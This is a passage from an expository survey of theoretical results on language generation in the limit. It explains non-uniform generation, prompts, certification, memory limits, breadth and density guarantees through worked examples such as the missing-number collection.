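A weaker guarantee lets the number of examples needed depend on K but not on their order. Li and colleagues call this non-uniform generation. They proved that it is possible for every countable collection, as did Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) independently in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm does not provide this guarantee. Suppose K is again "all except 5", but the adversary holds back 1 and shows 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and so on. From the second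 step, the last critical language is "all except 1". The generator outputs 5 from the third step until 1 appears, which may take a million steps.

Charikar and Pabbaraju's generator goes through the first t candidates and keeps a running intersection of the consistent ones, skipping any that would make the intersection finite. For this target, six distinct examples are enough, whatever order they come in. By then the generator has included both "all except 1" and "all except 5", so it outputs neither 1 nor 5. However, the generator has to determine whether an intersection of candidates is infinite, which cannot be done with membership queries alone.

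### Generation with prompts

Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend the game to prompts. At each step, the generator receives a prompt and must output a new string of K that begins with it, even if it has never seen a string with that beginning.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan first assume that every prompt is robust, meaning that every candidate contains arbitrarily long strings that begin with it. One algorithm then succeeds in the limit on every countable collection. As before, it finds the last candidate that looks critical, but it now raises m until it finds a new string in that candidate that begins with the prompt. Because the prompt is robust, such a string always exists and the search ends. The proof of correctness is the same because the output still comes from the part of the candidate that lies inside K. The original theorem is the special case in which the prompt is empty.

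If the strings of the missing-number collection are numbers written in digits, "5" is a robust prompt, because every candidate contains infinitely many numbers that begin with 5. In the six-step example, a generator that receives this prompt at step 4 wrongly outputs 5. By step 6, it has adopted "all except 5", so it outputs 50.

Prompts are harder to handle when the only assumption is that K itself contains at least one suitable string. The last critical candidate may then contain none, and the generator would search it forever. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this by discarding candidates with no suitable string before choosing the last critical one. K is never discarded, so the proof still works. But the generator must also be able to determine whether a candidate lies inside a given regular language. A program can do this for the context-free languages without outside help. Kleinberg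 and Mullainathan left open what is possible for other collections.

When the generator must complete prompts, a fixed number of examples is no longer guaranteed to be enough for a finite collection of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show this with two languages over the letters a and b. Both contain every string that begins with a. Among the strings that begin with b, one language contains those of odd length and the other those of even length. The adversary can show any number of strings that begin with a and then give the prompt "b". The examples fit both languages, and any completion the generator gives is wrong in one of them.

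Without prompts, this pair would be trivial, because the generator could keep outputting strings that begin with a and would need no examples. Correct generation is so much easier than identification partly because the generator is free to stay with strings that belong to every candidate language, and a prompt can take that freedom away. The generator can then only guess until the adversary shows a string that begins with b, but the adversary must eventually show one, so the generator still succeeds in the limit.

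### No sign that the errors have stopped

A generator that succeeds in the limit makes only finitely many errors, but it does not learn when it has made the last one. In *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) contrast this with ordinary training, where engineers use measures of progress to decide when a model is ready. They ask when a generator could certify its own output. Their generator proposes an infinite set of strings at each step and may issue a certificate only if every consistent candidate language contains that set.

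The examples can eventually guarantee that all later outputs are correct exactly when every language K in the collection has a finite set of examples with an infinite closure. Arithmetic progressions meet this condition after two examples. The missing-number collection does not meet it for any target. In the six-step example, the generator is right from step 6 on, but when it outputs 8, the examples have not yet ruled out "all except 8".

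Someone who knows K can tell when the generator will make no more errors. Suppose K is "all except 5" and the learner again outputs the number one above the largest shown. Once 6 has appeared, it will never err again, whatever else the adversary shows. The learner can't tell this from seeing 6, because it doesn't know that 5 is the missing number. Mansouri and colleagues cite a general result that every countable collection has a generator for which one well-chosen example per target is enough to prevent further errors.

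On the missing-number collection, a generator that proposes infinite sets cannot always settle on a correct one. Suppose it could. When K is "all", there must be some finite sequence of examples after which it keeps proposing the same set G, whatever further numbers appear. Otherwise the adversary could make it change infinitely often while showing every number. G is infinite, so it contains some n outside this sequence. The adversary can now choose "all except n" as K, begin with the same sequence, and continue with the rest of K. The generator keeps proposing G, which contains n, and is wrong forever. Without "all" in the collection, a generator can settle on a correct set, though it still cannot certify that the set is correct.

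The uncertainty also explains why the original algorithm may cover little of K. It can never confirm that its current language is small enough, so it may keep moving to smaller ones. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) shows that on some collections the share of K that the original algorithm produces tends to zero, and that a different algorithm can avoid this.

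## What a generator must be given: access to the candidates, examples, computation and memory

Xu and colleagues proved that every computable language model hallucinates on some computable function. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm generates correctly in the limit from every countable collection of infinite languages. The theorems are compatible mainly because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator has a list of candidate languages and can check whether any string belongs to each one. Xu and colleagues' model gets only training pairs from a target function, which may be any computable function.

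A model must give the one correct answer to every input, while a generator may output any new string of K. Despite this difference, a program can do either task if and only if it is given a suitable list.

| Task | With a list of candidates | Without a list |
|---|---|---|
| Give the one correct answer to every input, after labelled training pairs | possible if a program can list the functions | impossible for any program |
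| Produce new strings of K, after positive examples | possible if the generator can query membership in the candidates | impossible for any program |

Earlier sections covered every entry except the last, which has a short proof.

### Why a generator needs the list

Suppose a program G is meant to generate in the limit from every infinite decidable set of positive integers, and it receives only the examples. The adversary first shows 1. At every later step, it takes the largest number that it has shown or G has output so far, adds 1, and shows the result. K is the set of all the numbers the adversary shows.

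G is then wrong at every step, because its output is never a new member of K. If the output is larger than the last number shown, the adversary jumps past it and never shows it. If it is not larger, the adversary has already shown it or permanently skipped it.

K is infinite because the numbers keep growing. It is also decidable. To test whether n belongs to K, a program can replay the game against G until the adversary shows a number that is at least n, which takes at most n steps. If n has not appeared by then, it never will. (If G ran forever at some step, the replay would get stuck, but G would also have failed to give an answer.)

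*On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2025) uses this construction to show that no generator of any kind succeeds on the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers. The replay argument also shows that K is decidable whenever G is a program.

The resulting languages can be very simple. The table shows the game against two rules from earlier sections. One outputs the largest example plus one. The other adds the gap between the two largest examples to the largest, and here it outputs 2 when it has only one example.

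| Rule | Numbers shown | Outputs | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One above the largest | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, … | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, … | the odd numbers |
| Continue the spacing | 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, … | 2, 5, 9, 14, 20, … | the triangular numbers |

Another generator could easily produce odd numbers or triangular numbers. As in the diagonal theorem, the adversary picks the target based on the particular program.

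There are only countably many infinite decidable languages, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem covers them. But their algorithm needs correct answers to membership queries about a list of all these languages, and no program can supply those answers. If one could, combining it with their algorithm would give a computable generator that needs no outside help, which the proof rules out.

Access to the candidates matters even when there is only one. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program can generate from a single target without queries exactly when the target has an infinite computably enumerable subset. The incompressible strings, which no program shorter than the string itself can print, have no such subset. If a program could list infinitely many of them, a slightly longer program could print the first one listed with at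 least a million characters. That program would be far shorter than the string it printed, so the string would not be incompressible. With membership queries, generating from this target is trivial, because the generator can test one string after another until it finds a new member.

### Collections too large to list

No list contains all infinite sets of positive integers, because there are uncountably many, and unlimited computing power does not help a generator with this collection. Some other uncountable collections are easy. For example, if each candidate consists of all the even numbers and any selection of odd numbers, the generator can output even numbers.

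Li, Raman and Tewari asked in 2024 which collections, countable or not, allow generation in the limit. Li, Han and colleagues answered this in September 2026 with a condition that resembles Angluin's. Each candidate L gets a finite set of its own strings, called its witness. L is active if the examples so far include its whole witness and L contains all of them. Generation in the limit is possible exactly when one can choose the witnesses so that, whatever the examples, all the active candidates have infinitely many strings in common.

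In the missing-number collection, "all numbers" can have an empty witness and "all except n" can have the witness {n + 1}. After 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, the active candidates are "all numbers" and "all except 5". "All except 8" is also consistent but not active, because 9 has not appeared. The two active candidates share every number except 5, so the generator can safely output 8. At any step, only finitely many candidates are active, and they share all but finitely many numbers.

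The condition is sufficient because the witness of K eventually appears, and K then stays active. From that step on, any new string that all the active candidates share belongs to K. The candidate "all numbers" has no tell-tale because a tell-tale has to rule out every smaller candidate. A witness only has to keep a candidate inactive until it is compatible with the others.

To prove the condition necessary, Li, Han and colleagues first convert any successful generator into one that ignores the order and repetition of the examples. Each target then has a finite witness, and the generator is always right after seeing it. If the active candidates shared only a finite set C, the adversary could show exactly C. The generator would then have to output a new string that belongs to all of them, but no such string would exist. The theorem establishes when a generator exists but gives no method for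 finding the witnesses or computing what the active candidates share.

### What the number of examples may depend on

Uniform and non-uniform generation are stronger guarantees than generation in the limit because they restrict what the number of examples needed may depend on.

| Guarantee | The number of distinct examples needed may depend on | Missing-number collection |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | the collection | impossible |
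| Non-uniform | the collection and K | possible |
| In the limit | the collection, K and the order of the examples | possible |

Uniform generation requires a finite closure dimension. Li, Raman and Tewari show that non-uniform generation is possible exactly when one can build up the collection in stages, each with a finite closure dimension. For the missing-number collection, stage n can consist of "all numbers" and the candidates from "all except 1" to "all except n", so every candidate belongs to some stage. The closure of any examples at stage n lacks at most n numbers, so it is always infinite.

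Charikar and Pabbaraju give an explicit number for their generator, which keeps a running intersection of the consistent candidates. If K is at position i on the list, the generator needs at most

max(i, m + 1)

distinct examples, where m is the size of the largest finite intersection of K with any candidates before it. In the missing-number collection, no such intersection is finite, so m counts as 0. The bound is therefore just the position on the list, which is six for "all except 5" and 1,001 for "all except 1000".

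The stronger guarantees also allow a generator to continue without further examples. Once it has received enough distinct strings, every output is correct, so it can use each output as the next example. This is unsafe for a generator that succeeds only in the limit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator may output 5 when K is "all except 5". If it then treated 5 as an example, it would discard the true language forever.

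### What membership queries cannot do

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm needs only membership queries to succeed in the limit. Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that these queries are not enough for non-uniform generation, even for collections of just two languages.

Their adversary tailors A and B to the algorithm. At each step, it adds a new string to both languages and gives that string to the algorithm. Whenever the algorithm queries or outputs a string that hasn't appeared before, the adversary adds it to only one of the languages, alternating between A and B, and answers any query accordingly.

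The algorithm therefore never finds an unseen string that belongs to both languages. Suppose it must be right after n examples. The adversary waits for its output after the n-th example and then chooses K to be the language that doesn't contain that output. If the algorithm keeps making queries forever at some step, it fails because it never gives an answer.

The only fact the algorithm lacks is whether A and B share infinitely many strings. If they do, it can search for new shared strings and needs no examples. If they share only ten, eleven examples are enough to determine K. An algorithm that does not know which case it is in may search forever for a shared string that does not exist. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this problem for finite collections by telling the generator in advance how many examples it needs.

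### How fast the number of examples can grow

Arenas and colleagues studied how many examples a generator needs for finite collections of languages from several standard families. This number is one more than the size of the largest finite intersection of languages in the collection, so they looked for languages that have small descriptions but share a huge, finite set of strings.

| Candidate languages | Examples needed in the worst case |
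|---|---|
| Context-free | no program can compute a sufficient number |
| Regular | doubly exponential in the number of candidates |
| Locally threshold testable | exponential in the size of the descriptions |
| Pattern languages | at least exponential in the length of the patterns |

The figure of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ examples for three ten-state automata comes from combining them into one machine that runs all three at once and has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 states. If this machine accepts a string of 1,000 symbols or more, it must visit some state twice, and repeating the symbols read between those two visits produces infinitely many accepted strings. So if the intersection is finite, all its strings are shorter than 1,000 symbols, and a two-symbol alphabet has fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such strings.

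A locally threshold testable language is a simple kind of regular language in which a string's membership depends only on how the string begins and ends and on the counts of certain short substrings, up to a fixed limit. Arenas and colleagues give an example with two such languages over the symbols 1 to n. In language A, each odd symbol occurs at most once and each even symbol at least once. In language B, each odd symbol occurs at least once and each even symbol at most once. Both are infinite, because A has no upper limit on the number of 2s and B has none on the number of 1s.

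The two languages share exactly the strings that contain each of the n symbols once, and there are n! of these. With ten symbols, there are 3,628,800. The adversary can show them all, and any new string the generator then outputs lies outside at least one of the languages. The generator therefore needs 3,628,801 distinct examples for a guarantee, although each language can be described in at most 77 characters. With twenty symbols, it needs about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ examples.

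The task is this hard only if the adversary avoids every informative string. If an example contains 2 twice, K must be A, and the generator can immediately produce strings with more 2s. Arenas and colleagues suggest that generation may be feasible in practice if the languages that models encounter have only small finite intersections, but they do not test this.

For context-free languages, the proof constructs two grammars from a Turing machine M. If M halts after t steps, the two languages share 2ᵗ strings. Suppose a program could compute, for any such pair, a number m of examples that is sufficient. If M halts, 2ᵗ would then have to be less than m, so M would halt within log₂ m steps or never. Running M for that long would be enough to determine whether it ever halts, but no program can do this for every M.

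The result for pattern languages is more surprising, because a learner can identify them from positive examples. For each n, there is a pattern of length 44n whose language shares 2ⁿ strings with the language of the two-symbol pattern YY. If a learner can identify K in the limit, it can eventually generate correctly, but there is no guarantee that it can do so after a reasonable number of examples.

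### Generating without remembering the examples

The generators described so far can use all the examples they have seen. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that remember nothing between steps, not even how many steps have passed. Such a generator can succeed on every countable collection of infinite languages if it outputs an infinite set at each step instead of a single string, and if the adversary shows each string only finitely many times.

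In the missing-number collection, the generator can respond to each example x with the set of all numbers above x. If K is "all except 5", this set is wrong when x is 1, 2, 3 or 4, because it contains 5, and right for every other example. The generator makes no more errors once the adversary has shown those four numbers for the last time, but it would keep making errors forever if the adversary could keep showing 1.

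A version of Charikar and Pabbaraju's rule shows why this works in general. Let x be string number n in a fixed ordering of all strings. The generator uses n in place of the step number. It goes through the first n candidates that contain x and keeps a running intersection, skipping any candidate that would make the intersection finite. If K is candidate number k, the rule can fail on a string of K only if the string is among the first k − 1 strings or lies in a finite intersection of K with earlier candidates. There are finitely many such intersections, so the rule can fail on only finitely many strings, and each appears finitely often.

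A generator that outputs a single string at each step fails because it cannot check whether that string has already been shown. Suppose it always responds to x with x + 1. If K is the set of all numbers and the adversary shows 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on, every second output repeats a number already shown.

If the adversary may repeat strings forever, a memoryless generator must be able to find an infinite subset of K from any single example. It can do this when K is known to be the set of multiples of some number. After seeing 12, for example, it can output all the multiples of 12, since they belong to every such set that contains 12.

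Memory matters more when the output should cover a large share of K. Kleinberg and colleagues calculate what share of K a generator can guarantee to cover infinitely often, for any collection of a given size. With five candidates and no memory, this share is 1/6. Remembering the latest thousand examples does not improve it, because the adversary can always make all of them uninformative. A generator that can choose which examples to keep can guarantee more, because each kept example can permanently rule out a candidate.

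| Examples the generator may choose and keep | Guaranteed share of K with five candidates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | all of K, or all but a vanishing share |

### Counting bits of memory

A memoryless generator can still use unlimited space while it processes one example. Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues count every bit of working memory in *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026), and their learner reads each string one symbol at a time. With a fixed number of bits, it can test membership in only finitely many languages, all of them regular, so they assume that K is recognized by an automaton with at most s states over an alphabet of k symbols.

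A learner with memory exponential in s can identify K exactly, because the collection is finite. If its memory grows only polynomially in s and k, it can still eventually output an automaton that never hallucinates and misses only strings of K of length at most 2s − 2. With ten states and a two-symbol alphabet, the automaton covers every string of K longer than 18 symbols and misses at most 524,287 others.

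The learner goes through the automata in an order that puts smaller languages before larger ones, ignoring finite differences. When a new string rules out the current automaton, the learner moves to a later one. It stores its place in the order but not the earlier strings. It eventually reaches a language that differs from K on only finitely many short strings, and it avoids errors by leaving out the short strings.

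Flammarion and colleagues also prove that a learner with a much smaller gap, missing at most k^((1 − ε)s) strings for any fixed ε above zero, needs a number of bits exponential in s. Their proof uses a communication game in which Alice has a long list of symbols and sends Bob one message. Bob must be able to recover any requested entry from the message, so it must be about as long as the list. A learner with little memory and a small gap would allow a shorter message, because Alice could turn her list into examples and send Bob only the contents of the learner's memory.

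The lower bound concerns the short strings, which an automaton of limited size can accept or reject in very many combinations. It does not restrict how well a small-memory learner covers the infinitely many longer strings.

### Two generators that cannot be combined

In ordinary classification, if two classes are each learnable, so is their union. Hanneke and colleagues show that this does not hold for generation. The languages in their example are sets of integers. Every language in the first collection contains all but finitely many negative integers and lacks infinitely many positive ones. The second collection swaps the roles of the positive and negative integers.

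Generating from either collection alone is trivial. For the first, the generator can output −1, −2, −3 and so on without using the examples, and it makes only finitely many errors. For the second, it can do the same with the positive integers. A generator for the union would have to determine whether the negative or the positive integers are safe to output.

This would be possible if the safe side had no exceptions. The generator could measure how far the examples cover −1, −2, −3, … and 1, 2, 3, … without a gap, then choose the side with the longer run. Unless K contains every integer, one run eventually stops growing and the other does not. Even finitely many exceptions can defeat this method, because both runs may stop.

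They also allow the adversary to defeat every other method:

1. It shows −1, −2, −3 and so on until the generator outputs a negative number that it has not shown.
2. It then switches to positive numbers, starting at least two above every positive number shown or output so far, and continues upwards until the generator outputs a positive number that it has not shown.
3. It returns to the negative numbers where it left off, and repeats both stages.

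If at some stage the generator never makes the awaited output, the adversary stays on that side forever. K is then a language in one of the collections, and the generator never produces a new member of it. If the stages alternate forever, K contains every negative number and lacks infinitely many positive ones, so it belongs to the first collection. But each positive number that ended a stage is an error, because the adversary never lists it.

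The failure requires at least one of the two collections to be uncountable. Two countable lists can be merged by taking candidates from each in turn, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm works on the merged list. Hanneke and colleagues show that one uncountable collection is enough, even if each collection has a generator that needs no examples. Collections of grammars or programs are always countable, so they can still be combined as long as the new generator can query the candidates on both lists.

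## From November 2024: covering the whole language without hallucinating

A generator can be right at every step and still produce almost none of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids errors by moving to smaller and smaller candidate languages, so the range of strings it can output may keep shrinking. This resembles mode collapse, in which a model produces only a narrow range of outputs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a generator could avoid both hallucination and this narrowing.

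An example shows how severe the loss can be. Let Bₖ contain the numbers from 1 to k and all multiples of 2ᵏ, and let the list be "all numbers", B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on. Suppose K is "all numbers", and the adversary shows 1 twice and then counts upwards.

| Step | Number shown | Last critical language | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | all | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | B₁ | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | B₂ | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | B₃ | 8 |
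| 5 | 4 | B₄ | 16 |

Every output is correct, because K contains every number. But the generator produces only powers of 2, which are 19 of the first million numbers and a shrinking share of larger ranges.

### Exact, approximate and exhaustive

To define breadth, researchers have the generator propose a set G at each step, containing everything it could output if its training stopped there. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, defined exact breadth and approximate breadth. Charikar and Pabbaraju independently defined exhaustive generation, which considers what the generator would output if it continued without further examples. Each definition requires its condition to hold at every step from some point on.

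| Notion | Strings outside K that G may contain | Strings of K that G may omit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact breadth | none | none, apart from examples already shown |
| Approximate breadth | none | finitely many |
| Exhaustive generation | finitely many | only examples already shown and earlier outputs |

A generator can achieve approximate breadth on the missing-number collection by proposing the set G of all numbers except the smallest one it has not seen. If K is "all except 5", G equals K once 1, 2, 3 and 4 have appeared. If K is "all numbers", G always lies inside K and omits one number.

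Exhaustive generation is even easier here. Charikar and Pabbaraju describe a generator that ignores the examples and outputs the numbers in a fixed order. For the positive integers, it outputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, so at step t its G contains every number from t upwards. If 5 is missing from K, the generator makes its only error at step 5. After that, its earlier outputs and G together cover all of K.

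Exact breadth is impossible on this collection. The adversary can use the same strategy that defeats every learner trying to identify K, but it waits for G to equal "all except n" rather than for the learner to guess that candidate.

### Why exact breadth leads to identification

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if a generator with decidable outputs achieves exact breadth on a collection, then some learner can identify that collection. A generator has decidable outputs if a program can determine whether the generator could ever output a given string. They published the theorem in 2025 at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science.

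Some generators have undecidable outputs. Suppose a generator picks a program p and a number n at random, runs p for n steps, and outputs the text of p if p has halted by then, or a fixed string if it hasn't. It can output the text of p only if p halts, so a program that could decide its outputs would solve the halting problem.

Language models that choose one token at a time satisfy the condition. To find out whether a model could output "the cat sat", a program checks whether the model could start with "the", follow it with "cat", then "sat", and then stop. Each check ends because the model does only a finite amount of computation per token. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that this still holds if the model consults another system, such as a code interpreter, between tokens. A model that gives every token a positive probability after every beginning can output any string, so it covers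 all of K but can also produce every falsehood.

At step t, the learner adds the examples seen so far to the generator's set G and compares the result with the first t candidates on the first t strings. It guesses the first candidate that agrees on all of those strings. Once the generator has exact breadth, the combined set is K, and the learner settles on the first position where K appears in the list, for the same reason that a learner with labelled examples does.

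The learner benefits from being able to establish that the generator cannot output a particular string. In the missing-number collection, for instance, learning that 5 lies outside G is as useful as a negative label on 5. The generator's outputs alone would not help, since they are just more positive examples. If the generator receives actual negative examples, exact breadth becomes possible for every countable collection.

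### Random examples

As with identification, the same limit applies when the examples are random draws from a distribution over all of K. Kalavasis and colleagues ask how quickly the chance of failure falls with the number of examples, n. They call the rate exponential if this chance is at most

C · e^(−cn)

for some positive constants C and c, which may depend on K and on the distribution.

Every countable collection has a generator that reaches this rate if breadth is not required. If exact breadth is required and the collection is identifiable, a generator can reach an almost exponential rate. If the collection is not identifiable, then for every generator with decidable outputs there is a distribution on which the chance of failure does not tend to zero.

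The negative result is proved by contradiction, using a majority vote. Suppose a learner's chance of misidentifying K settled below one half. Splitting the examples into batches, running the learner on each batch and taking the majority answer would then make the chance of error fall almost exponentially. The error probabilities for n = 1, 2, 3, ... would have a finite sum, so the learner would almost certainly make only finitely many errors. But on an unidentifiable collection, for every learner there is some distribution on which it errs infinitely often with probability at least one third. Kalavasis and colleagues proved this by strengthening a result that Angluin published in 1988.

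A generator with an exponential rate can still need a huge number of examples, because the constants depend on how likely each example is. Suppose K is "all except 5" and the generator proposes everything except the smallest unseen number. It fails only until 1, 2, 3 and 4 have all appeared. If each of them has probability at least 1/16, the chance of failure after 200 examples is at most 4 × (15/16)²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 100,000. If one of them has probability one in a billion, the generator will probably need hundreds of millions of examples or more, although the rate is still exponential.

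### A collection that defeats every generator

The theorem about decidable outputs left open whether a generator without decidable outputs could achieve breadth. Charikar and Pabbaraju ruled this out for one simple collection. This collection contains the set of all integers and, for each integer i, the set of all integers from i upwards. Generating without breadth is trivial here, because one more than the largest example is always in the language.

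The adversary starts with 0, 1, 2 and so on. K might be the integers from 0 upwards, so a generator that succeeds at exhaustive generation must at some step propose only finitely many negative numbers. The adversary then shows −1 and counts upwards again until the generator proposes only finitely many numbers below −1. It continues in the same way with −2, −3 and so on.

The adversary eventually shows every integer, so K is the set of all integers. But at infinitely many steps, G omits all but finitely many of the numbers below some point. The generator has seen and output only finitely many strings by then, so these cannot include all the numbers G omits. Exhaustive generation therefore fails, and so does exact breadth, because any generator with exact breadth also generates exhaustively.

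### A weaker kind of tell-tale

By the end of 2024, both groups had built on these results to determine which collections allow each kind of breadth. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas showed in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) that exact breadth is possible if and only if every candidate has a tell-tale set. This holds for all generators, including those no program can implement.

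The proof generalises the adversary from the missing-number collection. If a candidate L has no tell-tale, any finite set of its strings also lies inside some smaller candidate. The adversary enumerates such a candidate until G matches it, at which point G differs from L. The adversary then adds a string of L that it had left out, finds another smaller candidate containing everything shown so far, and repeats. Either G fails to match one of the smaller candidates, or the adversary enumerates all of L while G differs from L infinitely often.

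This argument works for any property that a generator can have for only one candidate at a time. Kalavasis and colleagues use it to show that when some candidate lacks a tell-tale, no generator can always end up scoring strictly better on K than on every other candidate, whatever the score measures. The argument also covers what they call unambiguous generation, in which G may contain false strings but must differ from K on fewer strings than it differs from any other candidate.

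Approximate breadth does not have this property, since a single set can be almost all of two languages at once. For example, "all except 5 and 6" omits one string from "all except 5" and one from "all except 6". The condition for approximate breadth is therefore weaker. Every candidate L must have a finite set T of its own strings such that

if T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L, then L′ omits only finitely many strings of L.

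Charikar and Pabbaraju independently found the same condition for exhaustive generation. The missing-number collection satisfies it even with T empty, because every candidate smaller than "all numbers" is missing just one number. The collection of integers on which every generator fails does not satisfy it, because the integers from i upwards leave out infinitely many integers.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm achieves approximate breadth whenever this condition holds. After some step, its last critical language lies inside K and contains the set T associated with K. By the condition, this language omits only finitely many strings of K. If K has a full tell-tale, the language equals K. The algorithm therefore achieves as much breadth as the collection allows under these definitions, without a check of which condition holds.

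But even the weaker condition excludes the regular languages. For any finite set *T* of strings over *a* and *b*, the language made up of *T* and all strings that begin with *a* is regular. It contains *T* but omits infinitely many strings, so the set of all strings cannot satisfy the condition.

Kalavasis and colleagues also worked out what happens if G may keep some false strings. The table shows which collections allow each combination.

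| Strings of K that G omits | No false strings | Finitely many false strings | Infinitely many false strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | those with full tell-tales | those that meet the weaker condition | all countable collections |
| Finitely many | those that meet the weaker condition | those that meet the weaker condition | all countable collections |
| Possibly infinitely many, but G still contains infinitely many | all countable collections | all countable collections | all countable collections |

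The last column is trivial because G can contain every possible string. In the missing-number collection, proposing "all numbers" at every step omits nothing and includes at most one false string, so breadth and correctness conflict only over that string.

### Generators that stop changing

Developers eventually stop training a model and release it, so one might also want G to stop changing. Kalavasis and colleagues call a generator stable if G stays the same from some step on. A stable generator can achieve exact or approximate breadth only when every candidate has a full tell-tale, so approximate breadth loses its advantage over exact breadth.

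The rule that omits the smallest unseen number shows the difficulty. If K is "all numbers", that number eventually appears and G must change to omit a larger one, so G never stops changing.

The general proof is a counting argument. The adversary enumerates a candidate L that has no tell-tale, passing through infinitely many distinct smaller candidates, each of which G must cover approximately at some step. Suppose G also covers L approximately, omitting s of L's strings. Each smaller candidate that the same G covers must consist of G and some of those s strings, so there are at most 2ˢ such candidates. After more than 2ˢ stages, G must therefore have changed, and the same argument applies to the new G.

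A stable generator can do better if it may keep finitely many false strings, as exhaustive generation allows. On the missing-number collection, it can propose "all numbers" forever, which covers the whole language with at most one error. No stable generator can guarantee even near-full coverage of that collection without errors. In general, stable generation with finitely many false strings and no omissions is possible exactly when the weaker condition holds.

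### How much of K a generator can produce

Omitting only finitely many strings is a demanding standard. Kleinberg and Wei ask instead what share of K a generator can produce over the whole game. They put the strings of K in a fixed order and let O be the set of all strings of K that the generator ever outputs. Its lower density is

lim inf as N → ∞ of (number of the first N strings of K that are in O) / N.

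The lim inf is the lowest level the share keeps returning to as N grows. The upper density uses the lim sup, the highest such level.

The upper and lower densities can be far apart. Suppose a generator produces all the numbers from 1 to 9, none from 10 to 99, all from 100 to 999, and so on. It produces about 91% of the numbers below 1,000 but only about 9% of those below 10,000. Its upper density is 10/11 and its lower density is 1/11.

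Density also depends on the order in which the strings are listed. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) points out that this order determines which strings count as early or important. For example, the even numbers have density 1/2 in the usual order but only 1/10 in a list that puts nine odd numbers before each even one.

No generator can guarantee a density above 1/2, even if K is the only candidate. The adversary can always show the first string of K that neither player has used, so it takes at least half of the first N strings. The generator gets no credit for repeating a string the adversary has already shown. If the generator also always outputs the first unused string, it gets half, and the examples and outputs together cover all of K. The limit therefore comes from the competition for new strings rather than uncertainty about K.

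In April 2025, Kleinberg and Wei gave an algorithm that generates correctly in the limit from every countable collection and guarantees a lower density of at least 1/8. They did not try to find the best constant there, but in later work they raised the guarantee to 1/2. The vanishing breadth of the original algorithm is therefore avoidable, even on collections that do not allow approximate breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* uses the same densities for generators that never stop making errors.

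The collection of the sets Bₖ shows how a generator can gain breadth without making infinitely many errors. Suppose it normally outputs unused numbers from its last critical language, but whenever an example rules out the language it used last, it guesses the smallest number that neither player has used. If K is one of the sets Bₖ, the generator eventually settles on that set, so it makes only finitely many of these guesses. If K is "all numbers", every guess is correct. Against the adversary who counts upwards, each new number from 3 on rules out the current language, so the generator produces nearly every number instead of only the powers of 2.

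Kleinberg and Wei prove that a generator required to name a candidate language at each step can always name K itself infinitely often, while naming only subsets of K from some step on. But on some collections, it must also keep returning to candidates of arbitrarily small density.

The sets Bₖ form such a collection. While the examples fit some Bₖ, K may be that set, so the generator must eventually name it or a smaller candidate. The adversary can then show a number outside the named set and move on to a much thinner Bₖ that contains all the examples so far. If this continues forever, the adversary shows every number. The generator has then named sets whose densities approach zero, even though K is "all numbers". Its outputs over the whole game can still have high density, because it can fill the gaps in the steps in between.

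### Holes in the coverage

A set can have a high density and still have large gaps. Suppose we remove the numbers from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k from the positive integers, for every k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Only 210 numbers below 2²⁰ (about a million) are missing. The remaining set has lower density 1 but arbitrarily long gaps.

Language models often represent strings as points in a space where similar strings lie close together, so a large gap could mean that a model leaves out a whole type of text. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore measure breadth by lower Banach density. This is the lowest share of K's strings that the generator produces within any window, in the limit as the windows grow to contain more of those strings. A window can lie anywhere, so outputs elsewhere cannot make up for a gap. The set with the missing blocks has lower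 Banach density zero.

On some countable collections, every generator that is correct in the limit loses breadth by this measure, leaving arbitrarily large regions of K almost empty. Kleinberg and Wei relate this to how the candidates contain one another. Suppose we remove every candidate that has a tell-tale, then every candidate that has a tell-tale among those left, and so on. If a finite number of rounds removes them all, the collection has finite rank. In that case, when the strings lie along a line, some generator guarantees the optimal lower Banach density of 1/2.

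The missing-number collection has finite rank, because the first round removes every "all except n" and the second removes "all numbers". The collection of all sets that omit only finitely many positive integers does not have finite rank. None of its candidates has a tell-tale, so the first round removes nothing.

On the missing-number collection, the following rule achieves the optimal value. The generator pairs 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on. When a number appears for the first time and its partner has not been shown, the generator outputs the partner. At all other steps, it outputs one more than the largest number shown. It makes only finitely many errors, and it produces at least one number from every pair that lies entirely in K. Any hundred consecutive numbers include at least 49 complete pairs, at most one of which contains the missing number, so the generator produces at least 48 correct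 numbers from any such hundred.

In two or more dimensions, where the windows are boxes, K's strings can be arranged so that the adversary forces a lower Banach density of zero, even if K is the only candidate. This second obstacle is purely geometric, since the generator already knows K. Kleinberg and Wei remove it with a filtered version of the measure and recover a guarantee arbitrarily close to 1/2 for collections of finite rank.

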